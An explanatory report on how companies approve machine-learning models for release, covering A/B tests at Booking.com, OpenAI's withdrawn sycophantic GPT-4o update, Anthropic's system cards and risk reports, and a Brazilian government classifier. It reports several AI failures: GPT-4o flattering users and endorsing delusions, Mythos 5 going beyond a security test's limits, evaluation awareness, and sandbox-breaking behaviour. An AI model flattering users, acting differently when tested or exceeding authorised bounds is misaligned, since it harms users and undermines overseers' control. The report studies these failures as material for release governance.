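Changing what a model predicts can help more than improving its score. Booking.com got some of its biggest improvements this way, for example by learning travelers' preferences from guest reviews instead of clicks. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) similarly describes a model that predicts whether a search with a particular filter will lead to a booking, which is closer to the company's goal than predicting which filters people will use.

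The 2019 correlation can't be assumed to hold for other models or companies. Booking.com had over 300 models in use by 2024 (Herrero and Livne, *Lifecycle of promotional campaigns in the online travel industry*, 2024), and other companies have found offline metrics that predict business results. Wilm and Normann (*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, 2025) tested one model at the German online shop OTTO with five balances between winning clicks and winning orders. They gave each version to a fifth of users for two weeks, for a total of about 26.5 million impressions. The main offline metric was how often the item a user clicked next was among the model's top 20. When it rose by 1%, clicks per impression rose by about 0.9% and orders per click fell by about 0.2%. The extra clicks more than offset the fall in orders per click, so OTTO sold more.

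These were five settings of one model in one shop, so the result may not carry over to a new design. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) also reports that offline gains consistently led to online gains with earlier versions of a delivery app's ranking model. But *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline metrics tracked revenue more closely at one stage of an advertising system than at another. An approver relying on an offline metric therefore needs evidence from the same part of the same product.

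### What a slow answer costs

Bernardi and colleagues also slowed the site down on purpose. According to a blog summary of their paper, *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), about 30% more delay reduced conversion by about 0.5%. If that is a relative loss, the site lost one booking in 200.

A larger model usually needs more computation for each answer, so it can recommend better hotels and still lose the site money. Suppose a site has 1 million visitors a week, 4% of them book, and it earns €30 per booking. A new model's recommendations would raise bookings by 0.3%, but the model would increase the load time of every page from 1 second to 1.3 seconds and add €1,000 a week to the computing bill.

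| | Bookings a week | Money a week |
|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | +120 | +€3,600 |
| Slower pages | −200 | −€6,000 |
| Computing | – | −€1,000 |
| Total | −80 | −€3,400 |

If the loss is proportional to the delay, every 0.1 seconds costs €2,000 a week. The recommendations bring in €2,600 a week after computing costs, so the model pays for itself only if it adds less than 0.13 seconds. The approver can use that figure as the limit on added response time. But the loss may not be proportional, since visitors may not notice the first 0.05 seconds of delay and may leave in large numbers after three seconds.

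Engineers can often reduce the delay without giving up the model. Booking.com ran copies of its models on many machines, preferred models with fewer parameters, and calculated some answers in advance. If the imaginary site cut the delay to 0.05 seconds, the same model would earn it €1,600 a week.

To find out where a loss comes from, Mavridis and colleagues divide visitors into three groups. The first group gets the old page. For the second, the site runs the new model but doesn't show its output, and for the third, it runs the model and shows the output. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the delay the model adds, and the difference between the last two is the effect of its recommendations. The comparison between the first and third groups matters most for approval, since real customers would get both effects.

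An average response time can hide the slowest answers. LegalZoom's *Putting Machine Learning in the Checkout Path* reports that the online legal service's checkout page loads in a few hundred milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of its models' answers took several seconds. Engineers redesigned the system so that the checkout didn't depend on the models. Because a late prediction is useless to a website, a requirement could be that 99% of answers arrive within 0.2 seconds, and that the page loads without recommendations if an answer is late.

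### The rules of an approval test

With enough metrics, a team can almost always find one that improved, so an A/B test works as an approval step only if somebody fixes the rules beforehand. For the imaginary site, they might be:

| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main metric | Bookings per visitor, where a 1% gain is the smallest worth having |
| Limits | At most 2% more cancellations and customer service tickets, and at most 0.13 seconds of delay |
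| Duration | Eight weeks |
| Stopping | Early only if the results clearly breach a limit |

A model that breaches a limit should not be approved, however much it raises bookings. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes such a veto for the recommendation system of a gaming app from the Chinese company NetEase. As with the lender's selection ratio, the approver also has to decide whether the whole confidence interval must lie within each limit.

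A case from the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows why one metric isn't enough. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that raised AUC from 0.774 to 0.779, after which business staff noticed that its predictions were biased. A model can rank advertisements correctly, which is what AUC measures, and still predict twice as many sales as actually happen. A repair reduced the bias by about 23% in offline tests, but it left AUC only 0.0016 to 0.0019 above the original model's, less than the usual variation between repeated runs (0.0022). Yang and colleagues want "joint acceptance", which requires a model to meet the business requirement and keep its ranking gain, and the repaired model doesn't clearly do both.

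The duration depends on the smallest gain the site wants to detect. A standard approximation for the number of visitors in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the booking rate and $\delta$ the change in that rate. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a 1% gain on a booking rate of 4%, $\delta$ is 0.0004 and each group needs 3.84 million visitors, which takes the site about eight weeks. A gain of 0.5% would take 31 weeks. The slow model's net loss of 80 bookings a week is only 0.2%, and the site would need almost four years to detect it.

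The site can shorten the test by counting only visitors for whom the two models give different outputs. If these visitors are 15% of the total and book at the usual rate, a test of the recommendations takes about 15% as long, or a little over a week. But the site has to run both models for every visitor to know whom to count, which slows the pages for everyone. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* describes two tests that lasted two weeks and one that lasted three because the researchers needed more retail orders.

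The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate during a test. If the new model makes no difference, but the team checks the results after each tenth of the planned visitors and stops at the first significant difference, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. Lentze's *Experimentation at Booking.com* (2021) tells teams to calculate the sample they need, run the test for the prescribed time, and then stop, rerun it or go "Full On". Reruns need a limit too, since a team that repeats a test often enough will eventually get a good result for a useless model. Stopping early because of harm is easier to justify, since wrongly dropping a model usually does less harm than exposing more customers to a bad one.

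The company also has to decide who applies the rules. Booking.com designed its platform for decentralized decisions, according to *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017). That makes it practical to run over 1,000 tests at once, but the people who built a model may also choose its metric. At NetEase, software agents propose, build and test models offline, engineers choose which ones go to an A/B test, and people decide on full release in a Launch Review.

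Zhang and colleagues warn that such agents can accumulate false improvements. Each model that passes the offline test becomes the baseline for the next one, so a series of lucky scores can look like steady progress. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the latest model with a much older one on fresh data.

### Harm outside the test

An A/B test is poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose one booking in 100,000 is for a flat that doesn't exist, and the new model doubles this rate. In eight weeks each group makes about 160,000 bookings. The site should then expect one or two frauds with the old model and about three with the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

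Some harm appears too late for an experiment to measure. A guest who books in January may not discover until August that the hotel is next to a building site. When the correct answer to a prediction arrives late, Mavridis and colleagues look at how the model's scores are distributed. A model that separates two classes well should give many scores near 0 and many near 1, with few in between. They say this check finds defects very early but can't prove that a model is good.

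Some of the people a model affects never visit the site. If a model sends more parties to holiday flats, the neighbors' lost sleep doesn't appear in its booking figures. Hotels are also affected, but the test randomly assigns guests, not hotels, to the old or new model. The two groups of guests also compete for the same rooms. If the new model steers a guest to a hotel's last room, a guest in the old group can't book it, so the new model appears to add a booking although the total hasn't changed. Assigning whole cities to one model or the other would reduce this problem, but there are far fewer cities than visitors.

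For these harms, an approver needs other evidence, such as complaints from neighbors or a follow-up after guests have stayed. A favorable A/B test can also miss a fault that affects users immediately, as happened with a chatbot update that its developer later withdrew.

### From notebook to live service

The version in an A/B test often differs slightly from the one that did well offline. Developers usually build prototypes in *notebooks*, documents where they run code piece by piece and see each result immediately. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about turning such prototypes into working services. They identified 23 kinds of engineering change, 20 qualities the changes were meant to improve, and seven trade-offs.

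Many of the changes automate checks that a person used to make. A developer working in a notebook can notice that a column of data is empty and stop, but a live service needs an automatic check. One participant's checks deliberately halt the whole process when the data are bad. Shome and colleagues call the work that developers postpone by watching for problems themselves *oversight debt*. They consider it unavoidable with notebooks, but that seems too strong, since a team could write some of the checks while building the prototype.

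Other changes affect the model itself. One participant had to rebuild a prototype with different software because the company's systems didn't support the original. The same person allowed only shallow decision trees, to keep response times short. Either change could alter the model's outputs, so an approver should ask for the offline tests to be repeated on the changed model. Hardware can also affect outputs. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) cites an experiment in which 14–17% of images were classified differently depending on the mobile device, and proposes that makers of industrial devices test the hardware, its software and the model in stages.

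The participants consistently said that nothing replaces validation in live use, and one described using A/B tests for it. There were only thirteen participants, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so their accounts can't show how common any of these practices are, but they do describe problems that an approver could ask about. One is how to monitor a model when its data can't be stored. A participant who handled sensitive client data couldn't keep any of it, and the researchers note that teams in this position have to rely on weaker signals, such as user feedback.

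Another participant remembered a change to a database query that caused no visible failure but gradually made a model's results worse. The change could have cost close to millions of euros. The developers had chosen not to tell the operations team about their decisions, to save time on coordination. The organization added automatic alerts afterward, which an approver could have required before the model went live.

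## Chatbot releases: favourable tests and a withdrawn update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. A small group of users had seemed to like the update in an A/B test. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

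The fault was *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, often through flattery or agreement. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. In the second, the company acknowledges that the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, with possible risks to users' mental health.

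### How small changes added up

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, whether users like the answers, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

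The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the approval signals have a combined weight of $w$, the total rewards are

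$$\text{frank: } 0.8(1-w)+0.5w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w)+0.9w.$$

The flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds one-third. Suppose three separate changes each add 0.15 to $w$, starting from zero. With any one of them, the frank answer wins by 0.755 to 0.645, so a team that tested the changes only separately would approve all three. With all three combined, the flattering answer wins by 0.735 to 0.665. OpenAI also evaluates the combined model before launch, but in this case the evaluation didn't measure the quality that had changed.

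### Four checks and a missing test

The company's review had four main steps:

| Step | What it examines | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Expert testing | Staff talk with the model at length and judge its behavior | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off |
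| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no result |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model. A sycophantic chatbot can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception and *hallucination* (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it used these more to track progress than to block launches.

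The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had set no metric or threshold for it, and none of the four steps tested for it specifically. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has an entire section on sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the release process.

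The A/B test couldn't make up for this, because someone who hears that a bad plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up, and the metric counts the fault as a success. Training had also rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, so its good ratings in the test were weak evidence that anything else had improved. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether they were getting good advice.

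### What the testers' unease was worth

OpenAI decided to launch an update that had good test results, despite vague misgivings from some expert testers. They were mainly concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company now calls the decision to launch "the wrong call".

The decision was probably harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault in its behavior, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 faulty and 190 sound ones. Their unease would raise the probability of a serious fault from 5% to about 17%. If a company canceled every update its testers felt uneasy about, most of the updates it canceled would be sound.

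But OpenAI could also have delayed the launch to test whether the unease was justified. Staff could have written 400 messages in which users propose bad plans, given half to the old model and half to the new one, and counted how many plans each endorsed. If the old model endorsed 20 of 200 and the new one 50 of 200, the new model would be 2.5 times as likely to endorse a bad plan, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.0, calculated as for the lender's selection ratio. The result would depend on which plans the staff chose and what they counted as an endorsement, but it would have been much better evidence than a thumbs-up rate. If the chance of a serious fault was anywhere near 17%, a few days' delay seems justified for a product that 500 million people used every week.

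### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI made several commitments:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
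- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

The first commitment matters most because it would have allowed the testers' unease to stop the April update. It doesn't specify how much unease is enough, or whether one worried tester can block a launch that nine others support.

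Both accounts date from the week after the release, so they can't show whether OpenAI kept these promises. Outsiders can check some of them easily, for example by seeing whether a later update comes with a sycophancy result and a list of limitations. The promise to block launches is much harder to check, because the public may never hear of a model that OpenAI held back. The company could publish how many candidates it rejects or delays each year because of their behavior.

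The commitment to explain small updates addresses another weakness. OpenAI describes its safety testing in public documents for big launches, but it expected this update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and the release notes had too little information about the changes. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt and compared it with the one used after the withdrawal, to look for the cause. Outsiders shouldn't have to investigate an update this way. A bank examines a model more closely when more depends on it, and by that standard a change in tone can be major when many people ask the chatbot for deeply personal advice.

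### Why a chatbot's requirements are hard to state

A chatbot has to handle whatever its users type, and many different answers may be acceptable. By contrast, a credit model only predicts whether an applicant will repay, and if the applicant gets a loan, the lender eventually finds out whether the prediction was right. SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, must brake if and only if a collision is imminent.

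Suppose a user writes, "I'm leaving my job to open a café." A good answer could congratulate them, ask about their savings or list the main reasons cafés fail. Plain encouragement might be fine for someone with two years' income saved but terrible for someone in debt. Because no single answer is correct, developers need people or another model to judge the output, and those judges may also favour flattering answers.

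A limit on agreement alone would also be a bad requirement, since a chatbot that criticized every plan would meet it. The developer could set two limits, such as endorsing at most 5% of clearly bad plans and discouraging at most 5% of clearly sound ones. Anthropic tests refusals by its Claude models in a similar way. Its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of whether the model refused harmful requests and whether it wrongly refused harmless ones on sensitive subjects.

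OpenAI points out that one default personality can't suit 500 million people, and that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. With so many users, even rare situations affect a lot of people. If one user in 10,000 asks the chatbot to confirm a delusion in a given week, that is 50,000 people. An A/B test on 100,000 users would include only about ten of them, so it would miss the problem, just as it would miss the travel site's rare frauds.

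Long conversations create a further problem. If a model endorses something harmful in 1% of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such reply in a conversation with 50 replies is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 40\%.$$

A chatbot's replies within a conversation aren't really independent. Once it has agreed that a user's neighbors are spying on them, its next replies will probably build on that. Tests of single questions can't detect this, and an A/B test that relies on immediate ratings may fail to detect it too. OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company also found cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so generally.

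### What Anthropic examines before a release

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply for access.

Anthropic published a *system card* with the release. Such a document explains how a developer built, tested and deployed a model, including its limitations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the card chapter by chapter. Its main chapters match those of the September card for Mythos 5.1, and they deal with questions such as these:

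- Could the model help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?
- How far could it automate AI research?
- Could it cause catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning that it pursues ends its developer didn't intend?
- How well can it attack computer systems, and do the safeguards prevent misuse?
- Does it refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones?
- When it works as an agent, can hidden instructions on a web page take control of it?
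- Does it mislead users or ignore explicit limits?

For catastrophic risks, Anthropic also publishes a regular *risk report*, which resembles the safety case for SMIRK. The misalignment part of the August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims and lists limitations, such as that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic's rules require it to explain how this changes the analysis. The card for Mythos 5.2 contains such an explanation.

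The claims give probabilities in words rather than numbers. They say that severe misalignment that is present throughout a model's behavior but unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. An approver needs to know what these words mean. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the probability that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.8%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, more than five times as high.

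Anthropic makes the decision itself. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the company's rules on catastrophic risk, the test results go through internal feedback to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides. The officer may have to settle disagreements. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior people had argued on both sides. This detail came from a review of Anthropic's own report, which the company had Claude write and then published. The review also describes one section of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports", which Anthropic accepts as fair criticism.

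The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's behavior in real use is harder to predict if the model shows suspicion that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much this suspicion changes the behavior.

### Judgment without a number

Mowshowitz has a different objection, that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't yet replace the rare experts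 needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite conclusion, since even an estimate of 30 days might not have been enough.

Mowshowitz thinks this method usually leads to good decisions, but rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The day after the release, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models.

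OpenAI gave favorable metrics too much weight against its testers' judgment, while Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's judgment isn't tied to any metric. A developer could avoid both problems by letting either test results or testers' judgment stop a release. A model that missed a threshold fixed in advance couldn't launch, and serious unease among testers would delay a launch until someone had investigated it. This would also delay some sound models. If testers wrongly object to 20% of them and the tests wrongly fail 10%, and these errors are unrelated, 28% would be delayed.

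Anthropic's rules have moved from yes-or-no thresholds toward overall assessments of risk. That is understandable when nobody knows which test score corresponds to a dangerous ability, but it makes a bad result easier to explain away.

### When the developer approves its own model

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether to release models that they built and want to sell. The bank regulators' guidance, which calls for effective challenge, excludes generative AI. The testers who were uneasy about OpenAI's update were the company's own staff, and they couldn't stop the launch.

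Developers also use outside testers. METR examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026). METR wasn't paid. It had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

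METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August risk report, under even tighter conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell how often developers use such vetoes, because vetoed reviews aren't published. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

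Outside testers can still change a developer's assessment. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a security test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic investigated the incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the September system card, Anthropic says it raised the misalignment rating to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also says that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, although it runs most of the tests itself. Anthropic doesn't describe these testers as able to stop a release.

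The second reply is to publish system cards, which let outsiders criticize a decision, as Mowshowitz does. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Simula, a Norwegian research center, compared the transparency and verifiability of several Anthropic cards with those of cards from OpenAI and Google. A careful reader can find weak arguments and missing tests in a card, but can't rerun a test on data that the developer keeps private or judge an incident that the card leaves out. Claude's review criticized Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents.

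A developer also applies its own publication rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses Anthropic of missing its own deadline for explaining how an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, changed the risk analysis. If the accusation is correct, the rule was useful mainly because it gave critics a standard to cite.

This kind of review is still quite new. Anthropic (2025) described its first risk report, on Claude Opus 4, as an early pilot. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report.

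The third reply is *staged release*, which limits who can use a model until the developer knows more about it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because of its abilities in cybersecurity, although the company's rules on catastrophic risk didn't require this.

With version 5.2, most people get Fable. When Fable's safeguards block a request about biology or cybersecurity, an older model answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In early tests, Fable's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version's, which Anthropic says were no more robust. The drop alone doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new ones block 450. Users benefit if those 450 include all 100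 dangerous requests, but the drop would also be 55% if they included only 60. An approver would need to see how the safeguards handle requests that testers already know are dangerous.

Restricting access to vetted organizations wouldn't have prevented the harm from GPT-4o, since sycophancy affects ordinary users. A slower rollout could have helped. OpenAI recognized the problem after about two days of full use, partly from users' feedback. If it had first given the update to 5% of its 500 million weekly users, at most about 25 million people would have received it. But a slower rollout would have worked only if staff had read the complaints as well as counting the thumbs-up ratings.

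## A government text classifier with no agreed threshold

A team working for Brazil's federal government built a model that sorts citizens' policy proposals by theme, but nobody decided how often it had to be right. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, a case study from November 2026, follows the model's development from January 2025 to March 2026.

The proposals come from Brasil Participativo, a website where citizens suggest policies and vote on them. It has received over 60,000 proposals since 2023, more than officials can read. A model that labels each one by topic, such as "housing" or "energy", could help managers write reports and replies, or recommend proposals to citizens. One government body owns the platform, a state-owned company hosts it, and an outside team develops it under a cooperation agreement.

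### Ninety-five requirements and no specification

The project had no document listing its requirements, so the researchers reconstructed them from 43 records: 10 task descriptions, 15 code changes, 6 notebooks, 5 presentations and 7 sets of meeting notes. They then interviewed four engineers and two political scientists, one of whom had directed the body that owns the platform. The first author, Ronivaldo Ferreira, had worked on the team as an engineer since January 2025. He conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis.

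| | Reconstructed | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements (what the system does) | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirements (how well it does it) | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance criteria (when to accept an output) | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria (how to assess the system) | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria (what makes the project worthwhile) | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

A requirement counts as written down only if a task description or meeting note stated it, so one that appeared only in a script or presentation counts as unwritten. The records came from the developers' side, so the count would miss a success criterion in a ministry's files. The total of 38, or 40%, is therefore rough. The count of zero for success criteria is more convincing because the interviews support it. Nobody described a shared threshold, and one of the political scientists admitted expecting "a high hit rate"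 that nobody had defined.

A likely reason is that the developers had proposed the AI work themselves. It wasn't in the first work plan, and the former director said the government body "just gave the OK". Officials who had only agreed to an experiment had little reason to define what would make it a success.

### Scores, examples and political judgment

The team assessed the classifier with technical scores, which were easy to record. Of the 61 acceptance, evaluation and success criteria that the researchers could place in the project's history, most were technical metrics or checks that the software worked. Only one was a judgment by a subject-matter expert, and none was a political condition.

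In the interviews, these other judgments mattered much more. Experts read proposals alongside their assigned themes and asked whether the match made sense. After one review, they found the classification "still very far off". The developers learned from this that the model needed work, but not how much better it had to get.

There was also a political judgment about whether the system was "mature enough" to go live without harming the platform's credibility. That concern is reasonable, since a citizen whose proposal on domestic violence ends up under "sport" may conclude that nobody read it. But without a stated limit on such mistakes, the developers couldn't know when they had done enough. One participant said the electoral calendar blocked deployment of a version the team considered ready, although nobody had measured its readiness. The researchers found no evidence that the classifier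 ever went into production.

### What an F1 score leaves out

One engineer said that presenting "the F1" didn't help stakeholders understand what the result meant. The F1 score, a common metric in research papers, is the harmonic mean of precision and *recall*, which is the share of a theme's proposals that the model finds. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values.

Suppose 100 proposals are about housing, and the model labels 80 proposals "housing", 60 of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67. A manager might misread the F1 as the share of labels that are correct, which is 75%. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out that an average of precision and recall can't be interpreted as a probability. They suggest converting F1 to $F_1/(2-F_1)$, which is the share of proposals labelled correctly among all those that are about housing or received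 that label. Here, that is 60 of 120, or 0.50.

The Brazilian classifier had 36 themes, so its developers also had to combine the scores for different themes. They used *macro F1*, which gives every theme equal weight. In *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), Ferreira and Rocha report a macro F1 of about 0.51 for the best version, although its accuracy was about 67%. Rare themes probably explain much of the gap. The largest theme had 1,642 of the 8,150 training examples, and the three smallest had 23 in total. The classifier could be quite useful to a manager who works on a common theme but useless to one who works on a rare theme, and the macro F1 doesn't show this difference.

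Even the name "macro F1" is ambiguous. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes two formulas with that name whose results can differ by as much as 0.5. A British tool for sorting consultation responses scored 0.816 in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), but this government team calculated F1 for each response and averaged the results, so the score can't be compared with the 0.51.

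A more serious problem was that the Brazilian score measured agreement with another model. In April 2025 a language model, Gemma 3, labeled about 10,000 proposals in 95 minutes. *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals* (Ferreira, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) treated its labels as the "gold standard" for evaluating an earlier version of the system. The team also trained and tested the later classifier on such labels, and didn't start auditing them until October.

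For the audit, three experts labeled 200 proposals without seeing Gemma's answers. At least two of them agreed on 159, and Gemma matched the majority on only 80 of those. The classifier's 67% accuracy therefore measures how often it reproduced Gemma's labels, which experts would reject about half the time. Stakeholders could not have learned this from the F1 score, even with a clear explanation of the formula. If both percentages held for the same proposals, the classifier could agree with the experts on 17% to 83% of them.

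The experts reached no majority on the other 41 proposals. The former director said almost every proposal involves several policies, so some of the disagreement may come from asking for a single theme. No model could have met a requirement to agree with every expert 95% of the time.

### Requirements that appeared during development

The team had developed the model on laboratory computers with graphics processors, which speed up the calculations. The production servers turned out to have none, so the model had to run on ordinary processors. The researchers found no evidence that this reduced its accuracy, but nobody had written down this deployment requirement at the start.

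The developers found other conditions when they connected the model to the rest of the platform. The product team expected three themes with their scores, but received one theme with three scores. Labeling existing proposals required writing to a production database, and the developers had no credentials for it. A participant in Ferreira and Rocha's study said that access requests usually took two to three months, and that the first access to the database had taken six to eight months.

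The themes took longest to settle. The government body, the developers and the platform's moderators exchanged a draft list, but when it seemed nearly finished, it turned out not to be what was wanted. The team then adapted the federal government's standard vocabulary, which managers already knew. The former director criticized this vocabulary as the language of the administration rather than of citizens. During the interview, months after the period studied, Ferreira showed the former director a table of results, and the director asked whether each proposal could have only one tag.

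*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* uses such episodes to argue that building a model is partly a way of finding out what people require. The argument is convincing for the themes, because people who can't describe a useful category in advance may still recognize a bad one immediately, and the developers needed something to show them.

This argument is less convincing for the servers, because somebody could have asked the hosting company about its hardware in the first month, and the project's early records already mentioned limits of the computing environment. The researchers acknowledge that some late changes only corrected defects or decisions that people hadn't thought through. Of the 32 functional and non-functional requirements they could assign to a phase, 20 first appeared in the records after the initial phase, but people may have known about them long before then.

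Ferreira's role may also have influenced the findings, because an engineer may find it easier to conclude that nobody could have known a requirement than that the team forgot to ask. The second author reviewed all the coding of the interviews, and 19 of the 41 points raised in that review led to changes, but the participants didn't check the final findings. But an outsider might never have obtained the meeting notes, and the study includes plenty that is unflattering to the team. The study is good evidence that a project can get this far without a threshold. Finding out how often this happens would take interviews and surveys across many organizations.

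### Citizens and users

The researchers found no substantive discussion of whether the classifier worked equally well for different groups of citizens. Their interview guide didn't ask about bias, so the team may have considered it without saying so. There was reason to test for bias because the proposals are often colloquial, and a model that handles official Portuguese better than everyday speech could misfile more proposals from people with less schooling. Those people might then have less influence on the reports that managers read.

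The researchers also found no evidence that anyone had tested whether the labels helped the people meant to use them, so it is unclear whether managers saved time or spent it correcting themes. In the accounts the researchers collected, citizens had no part in defining or checking the categories, but no citizens or ministry managers were interviewed.

British evaluations of similar tools show that both kinds of test are possible. The Incubator for AI compared results by disability status and found almost equal F1 scores, 0.819 for disabled respondents and 0.815 for others. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) found no systematic differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. This evidence is limited because the participants came from an online research panel and only seven had no formal qualifications. The department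 also collected feedback from 15 users, all of whom were likely to recommend the tool, although some reported overlapping themes and misread opinions.

### What an approver could have settled first

An approver could have accepted that the themes would change and still insisted on a threshold before the final test. The developers would show prototypes to managers, settle the list of themes, and then agree on how good the labels had to be. The researchers similarly recommend agreeing early on an expert review of a sample, with an explicit threshold, and on a plan for evaluating the classifier in use. They also want someone to be responsible for the list of themes and someone with enough authority to resolve problems with servers and access.

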